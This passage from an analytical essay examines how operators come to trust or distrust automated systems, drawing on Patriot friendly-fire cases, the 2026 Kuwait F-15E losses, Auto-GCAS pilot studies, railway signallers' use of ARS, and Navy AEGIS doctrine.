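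That is only one reading of the tests. Hawley doesn't say how many tests there were or how often crews caught the computer's errors, and an operator can doubt a track without knowing how to check it in a few seconds. But he doesn't describe crews rejecting correct classifications because of what happened in 2003. He does warn that operators who trust automation too little and insist on supervising every step could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack. He presents this as a risk for any highly automated system and gives no example from Patriot's later service.

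The job itself also makes distrust less likely to last. Vane described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to Hawley, long periods without trouble make operators complacent, and crews find it hard to stay wary. If he is right, an operator who finished training with healthy doubts would probably lose some of them during her first quiet year, even if the software had not improved.

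### Why buying and firing Patriot doesn't prove trust

Governments have kept using Patriot, which seems to be evidence against lasting distrust. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a later version of Axe's article, links to a report that Ukraine was firing Patriot missiles as fast as it received them. It also mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s in August 2024. If those reports are true, the accident didn't stop Ukraine from using the system.

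The United States had provided $800 million of support for Kuwait's Patriots by early March 2026, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). American and allied defences intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 attack drones during that year's war with Iran, according to Khaama Press' *First US Inspector General Report Says Iran Campaign Cost $33.4 Billion* (2026). These totals cover all the missile defences and don't give Patriot's share.

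A government can want Patriot without trusting it much. Suppose a city expects ten missiles, each of which would kill 20 people. A government that thinks Patriot will stop only four of them still expects it to save 80 lives, so it will want Patriot unless it can get something better. A government that expects Patriot to stop nine will make the same choice. Buying Patriot therefore shows that a government prefers it to the alternatives, but not how much the government trusts it.

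How a force uses Patriot would be better evidence of its trust. A commander who orders crews to stay in semi-automatic mode, keeps friendly aircraft well away and requires permission for each shot probably trusts the system less than one who does none of these things. But a busy sky or a shortage of missiles could justify the same precautions.

### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time (late evening on 1 March in Washington). All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It didn't say what kind of weapon had hit the jets.

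The *Wall Street Journal* soon reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. The account came from three people familiar with initial reports, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), which could not confirm it independently. The fighter had supposedly fired three missiles, one at each F-15E. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine also had unnamed sources for a similar story. The magazine's sources could be the same people the *Journal* spoke to, so the two reports aren't necessarily independent.

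The editorial director of New Lines mentioned the *Journal*'s report on 5 March but wrote that "the general consensus" still pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. The director then recalled the 2003 shoot-downs. We might expect this if Patriot's reputation had lasted for 23 years and was now shaping people's guesses about a new accident.

A person who did not know what happened in 2003 might have made the same guess, though, because the phrase "air defences" suggests missiles on the ground and Kuwait operates Patriot. It is harder to explain why someone would still hold that guess after reading the *Journal*'s report. Suppose a reader of the official statement thought it 70 per cent likely that a Patriot had fired, and that a report like the *Journal*'s was four times as likely to appear if a fighter had fired as if a Patriot had. After reading the report, he should put the chance of a Patriot at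 about 37 per cent. To still think a Patriot more likely, he would need to have started above 80 per cent or to put less weight on the unnamed sources.

Doubting unnamed sources a few days after an accident is reasonable, so even this wouldn't prove that 2003 had biased anyone. The article names nobody who shared the consensus, but it quotes a retired service member who had served in Kuwait in the 1990s. He found the accident "puzzling" and stressed how much training and support the United States gives to countries that buy Patriot. Someone who expected Patriot to fire on friendly jets because of its past would have been less puzzled. He is only one man, but nobody else in the article has known military experience, and he doesn't seem to have a lasting distrust of the system.

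By May, Defense News was reporting without qualification that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the jets (Scanlon, 2026, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged in Operation Epic*). Official accounts are less definite. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated 5 October, repeats Central Command's finding of friendly fire but doesn't identify the weapon or who fired it. The fighter is the better-supported explanation, though it still depends on unnamed sources.

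The uncertainty affects Patriot's record as well as Kuwait's. The Congressional Research Service lists 81 American aircraft as lost or damaged in the war and attributes only these three to friendly fire. If the *Journal* is right, the list contains no American aircraft that a Patriot shot down by mistake. But someone who blames Patriot out of habit will add three failures to its record and find the old suspicion confirmed. A bad reputation could last a long time this way, even if everyone is willing to learn from new evidence.

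Unnamed sources told CBS News that one of the pilots shot down over Kuwait was flying over Iran about a month later when a surface-to-air missile hit his jet (*Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, 2026). His return to combat is no better evidence of trust than Ukraine's use of Patriot, because he may have had orders to fly, or thought the mission worth the risk, even if he distrusted allied air defences.

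### What the case for inertia rests on

Researchers could show that crews' distrust lasted only if they had measured it at least twice after 2003, and preferably once before. Hawley's 2017 account contains no such measurements. The Army may have surveyed Patriot crews without publishing the results, but unpublished results can't support the claim that distrust lasted.

The claim has to rest on pilots' remarks during the war, the restrictions on firing and the lessons in operators' courses. The pilots didn't operate Patriot. The restrictions show what the Air Force allowed, whatever the crews believed. And a trainee can learn that the computer makes mistakes but still believe it when a missile symbol appears and she has seconds to decide.

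Even evidence that crews had stayed wary wouldn't show inertia, which would mean that they doubted Patriot more than its current performance deserved. Software tests were still producing errors like those of 2003 when Hawley wrote, so some continuing doubt was well calibrated. Hawley gives no error rates that would show whether crews doubted the system too much.

The Army's attitude to automatic mode clearly changed once, when it abandoned its early caution after the 1991 Gulf War and became more trusting. That caution came from studies rather than deaths, so the distrust that followed 2003 may have been harder to overcome. But the studies had warned about ordinary aircraft, and shooting at ballistic missiles in 1991 gave the Army almost no evidence that the warning was wrong.

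## Field studies of automation in service and the effect of the organisation

In 2014 the US Air Force began using a system that can take control of an F-16 fighter from its pilot. Researchers questioned pilots about it before and after that date, so we know more about how F-16 pilots came to trust their system than about how Patriot crews came to trust theirs. A British team watched railway signallers at work and recorded how often they stepped in to correct an automated system. Employers set rules for how pilots and signallers use automation, and some behaviour that looks like trust or distrust may come from those rules.

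### A jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a working jet when the pilot is about to fly it into the ground, for example because the pilot is disoriented or has blacked out under high acceleration. It pulls the jet up and then hands control back to the pilot.

Earlier systems mainly warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, point out that such warnings are prone to false alarms, that an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, and that a conscious pilot may misread them or make the wrong manoeuvre. These are the researchers' own criticisms. They don't report what pilots thought of the older systems, so we can't tell from the article whether years of false alarms had made pilots wary of the next one.

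The designers of Auto-GCAS had three aims, in order of importance: to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, to stay out of the way of the mission, and to avoid collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because pilots who find the system too annoying can switch it off, and then it can't protect them.

False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones because crashes are rare. Suppose a pilot makes 5,000 low passes in her career and would hit the ground on one of them. A system that acts too early on one pass in 100 would interrupt her unnecessarily about 50 times and save her once.

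Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort, to find out how late Auto-GCAS could wait before acting. They then rated their anxiety to help show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Engineers used these flights to set the system to act 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a pull-up would clear the ground. It rolls the wings level and climbs hard, as pilots learn to do in training.

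### Test pilots who began with low trust

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied how culture and organisation affect test pilots' trust in the system. They gave 15 pilots, aged 28 to 65, a questionnaire, interviewed them and observed them at work and at social events. NASA and the Air Force supported the research. The article by Lyons and colleagues comes from the same project and also covers 15 test pilots, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. Both articles emphasise the value of avoiding false alarms, and Lyons and colleagues call this the main source of the pilots' trust.

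Eleven of the pilots plotted their initial and final trust in the system against how capable they thought it was. At first they tended to trust the system less than they thought it deserved, and by the end only slightly less.

This is unusually direct evidence that service members can start out trusting automation too little. But the pilots marked their starting points from memory, after working with the system for a median of two and a half years. They also judged the system's capability themselves, so the graph doesn't compare their trust with its actual reliability. The study had no civilian group, so it can't show that military pilots were more distrustful than anyone else.

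The pilots said that healthy scepticism was an essential part of their training, which makes sense because a test pilot's job is to find faults before other pilots have to fly with them. An employer can therefore teach people to start with low trust without telling them about particular accidents. Koltai and colleagues suggest that fear of the consequences of over-trust, or lack of experience, could also explain the pilots' low initial trust.

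About two-thirds of the pilots said they would be comfortable with automation that did the whole job and then reported what it had done. Those with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS were the least comfortable with high levels of automation. Experience may have made the others more comfortable, or pilots who liked the system may have stayed with the project longer.

Some things raised pilots' trust before they had flown with the system. Pilots said they trusted it more because they respected the people who had developed it, and that they would more readily trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. In a companion study of the engineers, Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) attributed the system's success partly to how well the engineers' culture matched that of the test pilots. But the people in these studies had helped to develop or test Auto-GCAS, so they may have been more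 favourable to it than ordinary squadron pilots would be, a possible bias that Koltai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Rumours about the wrong aircraft

During the project, the researchers heard gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, but none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots also believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with other systems. Koltai and colleagues blame the confusion on similar names, heavy use of acronyms, the system's long development and possibly rumours spread by its opponents.

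In the laboratory experiments on spillover, people knew which machine had failed and had to decide whether its failure was relevant to another. The pilots who passed on the gossip had apparently blamed Auto-GCAS for crashes of aircraft that didn't carry it, a mistake those experiments didn't test. Correct information about which aircraft carried the system should be enough to change their minds. It would have much less effect on a pilot who knew the facts but considered all automated flight controls unreliable.

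Pilots also had reasons to resist the system that were unrelated to failures. Some people in the Air Force believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", so good pilots wouldn't need help. Several test pilots thought Auto-GCAS would benefit their colleagues but didn't mention any benefit to themselves, although nearly all had lost a colleague to this kind of accident. A pilot who sees no benefit to herself might leave the system off even if she is sure it works.

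### Trust after the first aircraft were saved

Auto-GCAS entered the F-16 fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from a society of air accident investigators, reports "fierce resistance" from pilots during the system's development, which had begun by 1983. The presentation lists four confirmed saves, on slides that the Air Force cleared for release in 2017.

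By then the resistance seems to have weakened. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found from first-year interviews that F-16 pilots generally thought well of the system and trusted it appropriately. They remained sceptical, but their trust was based on its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved. They tended to attribute faults to hardware problems. They also reported that activations hadn't hurt the system's reputation, which surprised the researchers.

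Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, and only 17 of them (about 12 per cent) had experienced an activation of the system. The rest had to rely on training, what colleagues told them and reports of crashes the system had prevented. Every low pass without an interruption was also a sign that the system wouldn't interfere with their flying.

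These results support the idea that a system's track record affects the trust of people who know it only from reports, although these reports were of successes. But the interviews can't show how much the saves contributed, because by 2017 pilots had also gained experience with a system that rarely interrupted them, and younger pilots may have replaced some of those who had objected. Test pilots had told Koltai and colleagues that older pilots would probably be the slowest to trust the system.

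Four saves are also a small sample. In the Beta model, someone who expected the system to work 80 per cent of the time, with the prior Beta(8,2), would raise that to 86 per cent after four successes. A pilot whose trust rose much further because of those four stories would be giving them too much weight, as a soldier can with a few well-known shoot-downs.

Pilots who blame faults on hardware could reasonably keep trusting the automation. If a sensor fails, a pilot has little reason to doubt the software's rules for when to pull up, and she can expect the system to work again after a repair. But if she blames hardware for every fault, no failure will lower her trust in the software.

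*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) reports that F-16 pilots' use of the system was strongly related to how useful they thought it was. Like the earlier survey, it draws on 142 pilots, probably the same ones, so it doesn't independently confirm that survey. But its result fits the test pilots' comments, because a pilot who thinks she will never fly into the ground will see little use in a system that prevents it, even if she trusts the system.

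Greater trust created a risk of misuse. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots flew, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower with it. The pilot's display shows two arrows that move towards each other as the system prepares to act. Koltai and colleagues worried that pilots would use these arrows to judge how close to the ground they could go. Ho and colleagues later found that the arrows could change how pilots flew on operations.

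ASASI's slides also cover a military accident in which the crew may have used automation too little. An Army Black Hawk helicopter crashed, killing seven marines and four members of the Louisiana National Guard. The slides include the question of why crews are reluctant to use automation. Crews could be reluctant because they distrust it, but also because of habit, pride in manual flying or lack of practice with the automatic controls.

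### Signallers who know when the system fails

British railway signallers work with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets signals and points according to the timetable and determines which train goes first when some are late. Signallers can switch it off altogether, disable it for one stretch of track, or set a route before it does.

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. Every five seconds for 90 minutes, a researcher recorded what each signaller was doing. The signallers then rated their agreement with 19 statements, such as "I understand how ARS works".

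On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring the system and 9 per cent intervening, with a range of 1 to 19 per cent for intervening. For the comparison with trust, Balfe and colleagues excluded two observations with major disruption and the repeat observations of three signallers, leaving 19 signallers. They ranked each signaller against others at the same workstation, which produced one group of eight low interveners and another of five high interveners.

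The low interveners trusted ARS more. They were also more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and that they could rely on it to work properly. High interveners found it less predictable, but the groups' ratings of its competence didn't differ significantly. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical work, contrary to what laboratory studies suggest.

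Their evidence for this is weak. They compared 19 statements across three kinds of activity, which makes 57 tests, and would have expected about three significant results by chance. They found nine, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but we can't tell which ones it does explain. A single observation may also be a poor measure of a person's habits. One signaller intervened much more on one day than on another, though he was at the same workstation and trains ran smoothly both times.

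Competence may matter a great deal even though it didn't distinguish the groups. The signallers all agreed ARS performed well in normal conditions, and most thought it performed badly when trains were disrupted. If everyone has nearly the same opinion of a system's competence, that opinion can't explain why some people intervene more than others.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Signallers who understand ARS may see less need to intervene, or those who do not intervene may never discover how poorly they understand it. Monitoring had no clear relationship with trust.

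The signallers had years of direct experience with the system's failures, and their average trust was neutral. Three strongly disagreed that they trusted it, yet only one chose to work without it during the observations. The others left it running and stepped in where they thought it would go wrong. If soldiers behave like these signallers, knowing about past failures could affect when they override an aid without making them reject it.

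Balfe and colleagues chose the two control centres partly because staff reportedly used ARS to different degrees. Signallers spent an average of 9 and 12 per cent of their time intervening at the two workstations in the centre known for low use, and 4 and 13 per cent at the two in the centre known for high use. Individual signallers differed far more than the centres did, though three observations per workstation are too few to rule out an effect of local custom.

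### Patriot, AEGIS and the rule for doubtful cases

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS can both launch missiles without an operator's approval, but CSET found that the two services use these systems very differently.

| Aspect | Army with Patriot | Navy with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default, in guidance from 2002 | A preference for human decisions |
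| Training | Drills, with little practice in judgement | Warnings that identification equipment can fail |
| Responsibility | In effect, crews left decisions to the computer | Explicitly with the sailors on watch |
| Automatic functions | A small number of modes | Separate rules for identifying objects, removing false tracks and firing |

Doctrine, an armed force's official guidance on how to fight, can make an operator rely on automation whatever she thinks of it. If doctrine makes automatic engagement the default, a Patriot operator needs a reason to depart from it. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work to identify an object, and they can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode.

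Doctrine also determines what a crew does when it is unsure. In a 1991 training manual that CSET quotes, the Navy warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working. It advised crews to send as many aircraft as possible to an object that didn't reply. But if time was short, they had to assume the object was an enemy.

So the Navy taught sailors to doubt their equipment, but under this rule a sailor in doubt could still launch. The British Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003 also failed to answer an identification request. A sailor who followed the 1991 advice and had no time to investigate might have fired too, even if she trusted her equipment much less than the Patriot crew trusted theirs. The decision to fire can depend more on what doctrine requires in doubtful cases than on how much doubt the operator feels.

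### Why the Vincennes may not be a case of distrust

The USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as relying on its own judgement instead of the machine's. But according to CSET, the crew didn't seem to recognise the correct information, and it could only have rejected information it had taken in. If the crew misread the display, or missed it under stress, the shoot-down isn't clear evidence of distrust, but it does show how people can fail even with good information.

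CSET cites the accident as a sign that people can fail even after the Navy has trained them to be sceptical of a system. But its quotations about that training come from the 1991 manual, three years after the shoot-down. The Navy may have taught the same things earlier, but it may also have written the warnings partly in response to the *Vincennes* accident.

The crew had other reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had suggested one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck the American ship USS *Stark* a year earlier. Crew members who remembered the *Stark* would have had reason to fear waiting too long, whatever they thought of AEGIS.

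### Training and certification

Unlike military operators, who get at least some formal instruction, car owners often get none. CSET notes that drivers may learn about a new automated function from written notes that come with a software update, with no exam or certificate. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, wrote after testing its Autopilot that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

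Without training, people can thus come to trust a machine too much after only a little good experience. They may also carry that trust to other machines. CSET cites research by Schwarz, Gaspar and Brown in which drivers who began with a more capable automated system formed a baseline of trust that they brought to other systems, which could be less capable. A recruit may therefore arrive with expectations from her car or phone, and military training would have to correct these as well as any fears about Patriot.

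Training can also leave out a system. Boeing added software to its 737 Max airliner to help keep the aircraft stable but didn't explain the change well to pilots. Two crashes and a narrow escape followed, and American investigators found that pilots hadn't reacted as Boeing had assumed they would. Those pilots knew too little about the software to judge whether to trust it.

Certification could help by showing whether an operator knows when a system fails, but only if the test measures this. Otherwise, an operator could pass by reciting the steps of a launch drill without having to spot a friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled as a missile.

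### Command climate and blame

A military unit's command climate, the working atmosphere its leaders create, including how they react to bad news, affects whether its members admit their doubts. The test pilots said they could have honest conversations with the managers and engineers of Auto-GCAS, and most reported good working relationships. This openness may have helped the engineers learn of problems before the system entered service, improving both the system and the pilots' trust in it.

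None of these studies compared units with good and bad climates, so this remains a plausible explanation rather than a finding. A bad climate would also be hard to detect with a survey, because operators who fear their commander might say they trust a system they privately doubt.

Blame can make people rely on a machine even when they think it is wrong. Suppose an operator disagrees with an aid 100 times and expects to be right in 60 of those cases. She would make 60 mistakes by following the aid and 40 by overriding it, so she should override it. But if her superiors punish a wrong override twice as severely as wrongly following the aid, she would receive 80 units of punishment for overriding and 60 for following, so she can protect herself by following the aid.

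In a civilian case, the British Post Office believed a faulty accounting system over the people who used it. This led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. CSET notes that people accepted the system's figures even though hundreds of sub-postmasters were unlikely to be thieves. A sub-postmaster who knew that the figures were wrong might have stopped trusting the system, but she could hardly have run her branch without it.

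The Navy's 1991 manual made clear that the sailors on watch were responsible. This could encourage them to check the computer's classification, because they couldn't use it as an excuse. It could also encourage them to fire, if they expected more blame for losing the ship than for hitting the wrong aircraft. The effect of responsibility therefore depends on which mistakes commanders punish.

### Freedom to adjust the automation

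Operators who distrust part of an automated system can act on that distrust only if they can turn off that part and keep using the rest. An AEGIS crew can turn on automatic identification for one area, or let the computer remove false tracks caused by weather without letting it fire. A signaller who distrusts ARS at one busy junction can disable it there and keep it everywhere else. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few such choices.

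Two operators with the same doubts may therefore behave very differently. Suppose a sergeant distrusts her route planner only in mountains but cannot switch it off for mountains alone. She will either plan every route by hand or accept mountain routes that she doubts. An observer might conclude that she distrusts the planner completely or that she does not distrust it at all. If she could switch it off just for mountains, she could still use it on flat ground, and her behaviour would match her opinion.

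More settings also give operators more to remember. The officer involved in the 2003 F/A-18 shoot-down didn't know, or had forgotten, that his batteries were in automatic mode. A system with several separate rules for identification and firing could cause similar confusion unless its display clearly showed which rules were active.

Airbus automation prevents pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing automation warns them but lets them go further. CSET points out that both companies' aircraft have good safety records, so neither approach is clearly better. Its comparison also suggests that pilots need to know which approach their aircraft follows, because a pilot who expects only a warning may be surprised when the computer blocks a command.

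### A cruiser with failing equipment

In December 2024 another AEGIS cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and narrowly missed a second.

In *Five minutes of chaos*, Military Times reports that Navy investigators called the accident entirely avoidable. It followed a rapid series of missepts, and the investigators pointed to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy released the findings alongside its investigations of the carrier's collision and a failure in the wires that stop landing aircraft.

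Equipment failures on their own ship should have given the *Gettysburg*'s crew a much better reason for distrust than old stories about Patriot. If the sailors did distrust the equipment, their low trust may have been well calibrated.

The sailors still fired on a friendly jet. They might have believed a faulty display because their hurried training hadn't prepared them to recognise the fault. Or they might have doubted the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly, and so taken the possibility that it was friendly less seriously. Distrust would have protected the jet in the first case but endangered it in the second. To find out which happened, investigators would need to establish what each sailor saw in the last few minutes, which systems they thought were working and what they expected to happen if they waited.

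An organisation can correct both rushed training and unrepaired equipment. Neither failure shows whether military experience had made the crew more or less trusting than civilians would have been with the same equipment and preparation.

### Organisation or military experience?

Soldiers and sailors both have military experience, so experience alone can't explain why the Army relied on Patriot's automation while the Navy preferred human decisions. The services' doctrine, training and division of responsibility explain the difference better. They also explain how a crew with private doubts about a machine could behave as though it trusted the machine completely.

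But CSET compared guidance and accidents, without measurements of trust from similar Army and Navy crews. The crews also did different jobs. The Army's guidance justified automatic engagement by how little time a ballistic missile leaves for a decision, whereas an AEGIS crew dealing with an airliner may have several minutes. A service that faces faster threats could rely more on automation even if its leaders trusted automation less. With only two services and a few accidents, we can't separate the effects of doctrine from those of the threat.

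Organisation also can't explain all the differences between people who follow the same rules. Signallers who worked at the same workstation and managed nearly the same trains differed greatly in how much they intervened. The amount of automation the test pilots would accept varied with their experience of Auto-GCAS, although they all belonged to the same small profession.

Past failures and organisation aren't entirely separate explanations of operators' behaviour, because organisations change their rules after accidents. The Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own in 2003, and similar restrictions were still in force fourteen years later. A soldier who joined in 2015 could have behaved cautiously because of those accidents without having heard of them. They would have affected her through the rules she followed, so a questionnaire about her trust might not detect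 their influence.

An army could test the two explanations by changing the rules in some units before others. Half of its Patriot batteries, chosen at random, could adjust the automation in finer steps during exercises while the other half kept the old modes. Researchers could ask every operator beforehand which accidents she knows about and how often she expects the computer to be right. If reliance changes in the batteries with the new rules but expectations stay the same, the organisation is affecting what crews do without changing how reliable they think the computer is. If operators who know about more accidents expect more errors under both sets of rules, past failures may be affecting trust, but researchers would have to vary that knowledge at random to establish the cause.
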